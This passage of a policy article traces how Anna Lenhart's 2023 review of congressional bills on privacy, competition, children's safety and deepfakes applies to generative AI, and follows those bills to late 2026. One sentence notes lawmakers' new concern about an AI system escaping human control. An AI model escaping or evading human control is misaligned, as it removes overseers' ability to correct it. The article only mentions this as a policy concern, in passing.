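Most of the six product design bills don't use the Section 230 definition, so Lenhart thought they might cover chatbots however courts classified them. Her main question was whether the same rules could deal both with manipulation through a company's interface or business model, such as endless scrolling or a hard-to-find privacy setting, and with manipulation through what a chatbot tells people.

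The DETOUR Act would prohibit large online services from designing interfaces that impair users' choices in order to get their consent or data. Hiding the setting that keeps conversations out of training could break that rule, but a chatbot that flatters someone into sharing a secret might not, because the manipulation is in the reply and the interface may be a plain text box. The bill would also ban behavioral experiments on groups of users without informed consent, which might affect a company that tests different chatbot personalities on different users. For children under 13, it would ban designs that encourage compulsive use. These rules would apply only to services with more than 100 million authenticated users in a 30-day period, and Lenhart did not say whether any chatbot had that many.

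The KIDS Act, from Markey and Castor, would regulate platforms directed to children. It would ban interface elements that unfairly exploit a child's age or inexperience to get the child to share personal information or stay longer, and algorithms that promote certain non-educational content to children, such as sexual material or encouragement of violence. Lenhart thought many generative AI tools would meet the bill's definition of an algorithmic process, which includes determining how a platform presents information to users. She was less sure that a chatbot "amplifies, promotes, or encourages" content when it answers a child's question. A general chatbot might also fall outside the bill because it isn't directed to children. She asked whether protecting children would require separate underlying models for children and adults.

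Wicker's PRO-SPEECH Act would forbid internet platforms from blocking users' access to lawful content unless the content interferes with the platform or poses a privacy or security risk. Lenhart concluded that developers might have to reconsider which prompts they block or discourage. For example, a company that refuses to write a lawful but hateful speech might violate the act. The Kids Online Safety Act, by contrast, would require companies to protect minors from some lawful material, such as content that promotes eating disorders.

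Lenhart's view was that the PRO-SPEECH Act covers generative AI tools, but this is doubtful for standalone ones. She relied on the bill's definition of a search engine, which must let users search for information using the internet and be able to return at least one result unaffiliated with its owner. Bing's chatbot fits, but a chatbot that answers only from its training doesn't return search results. Even for Bing, a court would have to decide whether refusing to write something counts as blocking access to content when that content doesn't exist yet.

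The two remaining bills would affect chatbots less directly. The Banning Surveillance Advertising Act would stop companies from using personal information to target advertisements, but a chatbot company could still match advertisements to context. The Social Media NUDGE Act would fund a study of ways to reduce social media addiction and the spread of harmful content, and the FTC would then write rules for large platforms. Lenhart thought the act would not cover standalone tools.

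### Competition and the cloud

Building generative AI takes a lot of storage and computing power. Lenhart said only Amazon, Microsoft and Google offered these as a service in the United States. The three companies also owned or invested in AI tools that ran on their infrastructure, so they supplied their own competitors. Both competition bills apply only to very large companies, defined partly by stock market value. Because those values had been fluctuating, Lenhart assumed that all three companies would qualify.

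The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would bar a covered company from favoring its own products on its platform in ways that materially harm competition. Lenhart gave the example of someone asking Bing's chatbot which video games to play. If Microsoft had trained the chatbot to suggest a disproportionate number of games from Activision Blizzard, which Microsoft was then trying to buy, a court might find that Microsoft had violated the act. She also suggested that the act would bar Google from designing applications that use its Bard chatbot to run twice as fast on its own Android system as on other systems.

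Her last example was a startup that builds an AI tool on Amazon's cloud. Amazon could not deliberately slow the startup's service or use data about the startup's activity to compete with it. This is her strongest example because the startup is plainly a business user of the cloud, and the clause on using customers' non-public data, as she quotes it, doesn't require proof of material harm to competition. The games example would be harder to prove. Activision Blizzard's games are popular, so even a neutral chatbot would often recommend them, and a regulator would need evidence of how Microsoft trained the chatbot. Rival game makers would also have to count as business users of Bing. All the examples assume that the service itself, whether Bing, Android or Amazon's cloud, is a covered platform, which doesn't follow from its owner's size alone.

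The Ending Platform Monopolies Act would forbid a covered company from owning another line of business that gives it both the incentive and the ability to favor itself on its platform or disadvantage competitors. The ban would apply without proof of unfair treatment. Since the three companies rent computing power to AI developers and also compete with them, Lenhart inferred that their cloud businesses, "at a minimum," would likely have to be separated from the parent companies. The conflict she describes is real, but the clauses she quotes don't specify that the cloud business must go, so a company might be able to comply by giving up its AI tools instead.

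For both bills, she asked how much detail Congress should write into the law and how much it should leave to courts to decide case by case.

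## What followed: Lenhart's later tracking, the report's use and the fate of the bills, August 2023 to December 2026

Seven weeks after publishing the June 2023 report, Lenhart started a second list, of bills from the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024). She first circulated it on August 3, 2023, and the university's exported copy dates from October 24. The list is rougher than the report, with jokes about bill names and requests for missing text, but it uses the same method.

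She was still finding problems this way, for example in the LISTOS Act, which would make large platforms report how well they moderate content in different languages. The bill covers services that let users "search for and access" other people's content, and Lenhart thought a court might decide that querying a chatbot trained on such content counts as access. She asked the sponsors to clarify the definition. She thought reports comparing languages could be useful for chatbots, since they work best in English. But a bill meant for chatbots would need a different structure, because developers filter content at several stages, from the training data to the finished application.

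### What carried over from the previous Congress

Fourteen of the 32 bills in the June report appear as reintroduced on the list for the 118th Congress. For ten of them, Lenhart recorded "no major changes related to generative AI," so most sponsors had left alone the definitions she had asked them to check. One exception was Senator Michael Bennet, who added "content primarily generated by algorithmic processes" to the Digital Platform Commission Act's definition of a platform. In an August article for Tech Policy Press, Lenhart interpreted this as a response to the popularity of generative AI, but by October she doubted that the addition changed much.

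In the August article, Lenhart insisted that Congress was not "starting from scratch" on AI. To support this, she added notes on some of the new bills, headed "relation to previous work". The October copy has six of these notes. Only two link a new bill to one in the June report, and in both cases the older bill is Representative Yvette Clarke's DEEP FAKES Accountability Act.

The notes on Clarke's older bill are useful because they compare how it and two newer bills would work. The AI Labeling Act would require visible labels and identifying metadata on AI-generated images, audio and video. Clarke's older bill would punish people who knowingly remove a disclosure. The AI Labeling Act would instead require developers, and the companies that license their systems, to forbid removal by contract and cut off customers who ignore the ban. Clarke's new bill, the REAL Political Advertisements Act,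 is a narrower version of her old one. It covers only advertisements, so it would leave much political content unlabeled.

Two other notes refer back to laws rather than failed bills, and one compares two election bills from 2023. The last note concerns a proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to remove Section 230 immunity from claims involving generative AI. Lenhart knew of no earlier bill like it. The proposal would have settled much of the argument over liability, but it would not have settled whether a chatbot is an interactive computer service, which determines whether several of the older bills would apply.

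### New categories and existential risk

Lenhart said the major change between the two Congresses was a new distinction between "near-term" and "existential" risks. The older bills mostly dealt with existing harms, such as discrimination and privacy violations. ChatGPT had made lawmakers think about more speculative dangers, including an AI system that escapes human control.

Some of the new bills clearly fit this description. One would forbid federal spending on an autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Another would have federal health officials assess whether people could use AI to develop pathogens or chemical weapons.

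The 118th list has new categories for task forces and reports, AI that benefits the public, and government procurement. Lenhart connected the first category with existential risk, which had changed the debate about AI, but only two of its six bills deal with a specific catastrophic threat, and both are about public health. Another would create a task force on civil liberties in the government's use of AI, and another would give agencies chief AI officers.

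Lenhart was skeptical of much of this category, which she called a "hodgepodge." Some of the bills would direct agencies to do things they were already doing, and she warned Congress not to give understaffed agencies more duplicate work. She did think task forces were a reasonable way to prepare for long-term threats.

Lenhart also widened the category for new agencies to include licensing. Blumenthal and Hawley had published an outline, not yet a bill, for an independent body that would license powerful general-purpose models, require documentation of them, and give researchers the data they need to evaluate performance. She wrote that she was "really excited" about the researcher access, which would help fill the gap on training data and red-teaming that she acknowledged in the same document.

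### The law missing from the June report

The procurement category includes the Advancing American AI Act, which had become law in December 2022. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to set policies for acquiring and using AI, with attention to privacy, civil rights and security. It also requires agencies to keep an inventory of their AI systems.

The June report omits this law, perhaps because Lenhart covered only proposals that hadn't reached the president. The omission left her without her best example of Congress acting on AI. In October she wrote that she had grouped the previous Congress's procurement proposals under risk assessment and transparency, but neither of the two she named appears in the June report.

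Government purchasing later became one of the more productive ways to make AI policy. In January 2024, Lenhart wrote that President Biden's executive order on AI and the guidance that followed would make agencies evaluate the AI they bought. The 2024 defense authorization required the Pentagon to assess whether its AI systems complied with a testing framework. She hoped these requirements would push the industry to develop standards that later laws could use. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

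### The argument over starting again

In her January 2024 article on the first year of the 118th Congress, Lenhart no longer claimed that Congress was building on its earlier work. She wrote that privacy, competition and social media bills had "struggled for attention while lawmakers 'started from scratch' on AI." Advocates had spent 2023 explaining how the older bills could help regulators deal with generative AI, "but the allure of newness took hold."

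Her main example was Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader. By her account, he believed that generative AI posed such new problems that Congress needed a more "innovative" way of consulting experts than public hearings. He had also published a framework for AI legislation, which Lenhart complained "lacks reference to concrete policies."

In a September 2023 report, Republican staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee argued for rules suited to each use of AI, saying that "a sweeping, one-size-fits-all approach" would fail and stifle innovation. They discussed the benefits and risks of AI in medicine, education and the workplace, and how existing laws already applied.

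Lenhart left room for the sector-by-sector approach. She described a possible "hub and spoke" system, in which one agency would handle general matters such as testing and disclosure while specialist agencies wrote rules for schools, vehicles or housing. The disagreement is over whether the central agency is necessary. A medical regulator can judge a diagnostic tool, but a company may sell the same underlying model to hospitals, schools and employers, and no specialist agency is responsible for the model itself.

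Schumer's case is stronger than Lenhart allowed. She had found that many of the older bills would not cover a standalone chatbot, and that none required disclosure of red-teaming for general-purpose models. But Congress did not need a new consultation to decide whether companies may exploit personal data or favor their own products, and members had already negotiated detailed bills on both.

The older bills faced other obstacles besides the appeal of new ideas. The House Energy and Commerce Committee had the most turnover of any committee, so new members had to learn the compromises behind a 144-page privacy bill. States were passing their own privacy laws, which made it harder to agree on a national standard. Lenhart mentioned both problems and expected little more than hearings in 2024.

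### Who used the report

The clearest outside use of the report is a podcast interview, *How Congress Is Addressing the Harmful Effects of A.I. ft. Anna Lenhart*. The episode's description closely follows Lenhart's introduction, including her quotation about what Congress had yet to propose. It also says she "shows" that Congress "is working to address" the harms of AI, which goes beyond the report's evidence because all the bills in it had expired.

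Lenhart did most of the visible follow-up herself, in her list for the 118th Congress and her articles for Tech Policy Press. According to her author biography there, she also served as a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Some later bills address questions she raised, but many other people were raising the same questions in 2023, so this doesn't show that the bills' sponsors read her report.

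Other organizations now track federal AI bills. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) groups them by subject, with sections on consumer protection and on restrictions for developers. The think tank American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists each bill's sponsors, enforcement and status. Both concentrate on legislation about AI, while Lenhart's report is unusual in looking for rules that would apply to AI in bills that often don't mention it.

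### The Kids Online Safety Act

Of the June report's main bills, the Kids Online Safety Act has come closest to passing. On July 27, 2023, six weeks after the report came out, the Senate Commerce Committee amended the reintroduced bill, dropping the phrase "an online platform that connects to the internet" from its definition of what it covers. Lenhart had relied on that phrase, and she now thought that the bill probably didn't cover generative AI tools, although it could still affect AI-generated posts on social networks.

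The committee probably changed less than she thought, because its 2022 version already contained nearly the same "community forum" limit.

Lenhart saw a reason for narrow definitions, because rules about spreading users' posts make little sense for a tool that produces content for one person at a time. The alternative was to write broad requirements and let the FTC adapt them to different services, but she doubted the Supreme Court would allow an agency that much discretion.

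The Senate passed the bill by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House. Its sponsors reintroduced it in the next Congress, and the Senate Commerce Committee approved it by voice vote on August 5, 2026. Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that the bill would still impose a duty of care and require protective default settings for minors. The committee's chair, Ted Cruz, said in *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* that it covered social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming.

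Cruz did not mention chatbots in that description, and the committee dealt with them in separate bills that day. The CHATBOT Act would let parents oversee how their children use chatbots and require parental consent before a teenager could open an account. Companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors obscene material or facilitating suicidal thoughts. If a child appeared suicidal, the company would have to provide crisis resources and notify any parent with a linked account.

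The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors in chatbots and limit how long companies keep and use memories of children's conversations. Cruz wanted parents to be able to choose a longer period, because a chatbot that remembers past lessons could teach a language better. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, thought unlimited memory would put children at risk.

These bills name chatbots directly, so they avoid the problem Lenhart kept finding of having to fit a new product into a definition written for social networks. But they protect only minors. Liu reported that the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology and seven other groups criticized the package for lacking enforceable AI rules on transparency, discrimination and personal data for people of all ages. The bills in the June report had addressed all three subjects.

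The House had already passed a competing package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, by 267 votes to 117 on June 29. It is a different bill from the similarly named KIDS Act in the June report. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the House package includes a version of the Kids Online Safety Act without the duty of care. It would require platforms to have "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales, and to offer parental controls for several kinds of service, including AI chatbots.

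Cantwell, Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn opposed the House bill. Critics thought the standard too weak, and Mary Graw Leary, a law professor, argued that companies could use it to defend themselves when families sued. Frank Pallone, the House committee's senior Democrat, replied that states could still impose a duty of care.

Free speech groups objected to both approaches. The Cato Institute's David Inserra said the Senate bill would let the government treat constitutionally protected content as dangerous to minors. Lenhart had asked in June 2023 how a duty of care would affect free expression, and the two chambers still disagreed over whether to have one.

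By mid-November 2026, neither version had become law. Mollenkamp (2026), in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, reported that senators were again trying to use the annual defense bill for online safety. They had added a different measure to the Senate's text, which would make it easier for victims of child sexual exploitation to sue platforms.

### Privacy, automated decisions and competition

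The ADPPA is not among the reintroduced bills on Lenhart's list for the 118th Congress, where she wrote that "this country STILL needs a comprehensive privacy law." In April 2024, Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who had disagreed over the ADPPA in 2022, jointly proposed a successor, the American Privacy Rights Act. The House committee canceled the bill's markup that June after Republican leaders objected, and the bill lapsed at the end of the term.

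Parts of the older privacy proposals have reappeared in legislation for children. Roll Call reported that the House's 2026 package includes data protections for minors and a federal registry of data brokers. The ADPPA would have created a similar registry, along with privacy rights for adults.

The Algorithmic Accountability Act's sponsors reintroduced it in 2023 with no major changes related to generative AI. That version still applied only to important decisions such as hiring or lending, not to ordinary chatbot conversations. The sponsors introduced the bill again in 2025, but it has not become law.

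Senators also reintroduced the American Innovation and Choice Online Act in 2023 without major changes related to generative AI. Lenhart reported that witnesses supported the existing competition bills at a Senate hearing that December on market concentration among AI companies. But the act's House sponsor, David Cicilline, had left Congress, and she thought the politics had changed since then. The bill lapsed in January 2025 without a vote in the full Senate.

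### Deepfakes

In January 2024, Lenhart counted six proposals that would require some form of disclosure for AI-generated content. The 2024 defense authorization created only a competition to develop detection and watermarking technology. Congress has done more about harmful AI-generated images.

The main law was the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes, and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The law explicitly covers images made with AI, but the removal duty applies mainly to services that primarily provide a forum for user content. A standalone image generator generally falls outside that duty, for much the same reason that it would have fallen outside several bills in the June report.

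Where Clarke's 2021 bill relied on labels, the Take It Down Act punishes one especially harmful use and makes platforms clean up afterward.

Another bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue over sexual deepfakes. The Senate passed it in January 2026, but Mollenkamp reported in November that the House had still not taken it up.

### State AI laws

With no general federal law, states have continued to write their own. In January 2024, Lenhart suggested that if Congress failed to act, states could base their requirements on shared technical standards, which might keep their laws reasonably consistent. She added that she wasn't advocating this.

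Some Republicans instead wanted to stop states from regulating AI. In mid-2025, 99 senators voted against putting a moratorium on state AI rules in a budget bill, according to Jackson (2025) in *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence?*. That November, Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported a renewed attempt.

In June 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration was offering to support the Kids Online Safety Act in exchange for a federal block on state AI laws. The proposed deal also included federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people's voices and likenesses from unauthorized AI copies. The package the House passed later that month, however, allowed states to keep stricter child safety laws.

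The state laws were still in place in December, when Smith, Lisa Klaassen and Kate Klonick (2026) described a continuing "patchwork" of AI rules in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections, and the three thought the new Congress might adopt a federal standard. That Congress will open in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that haven't passed by then.
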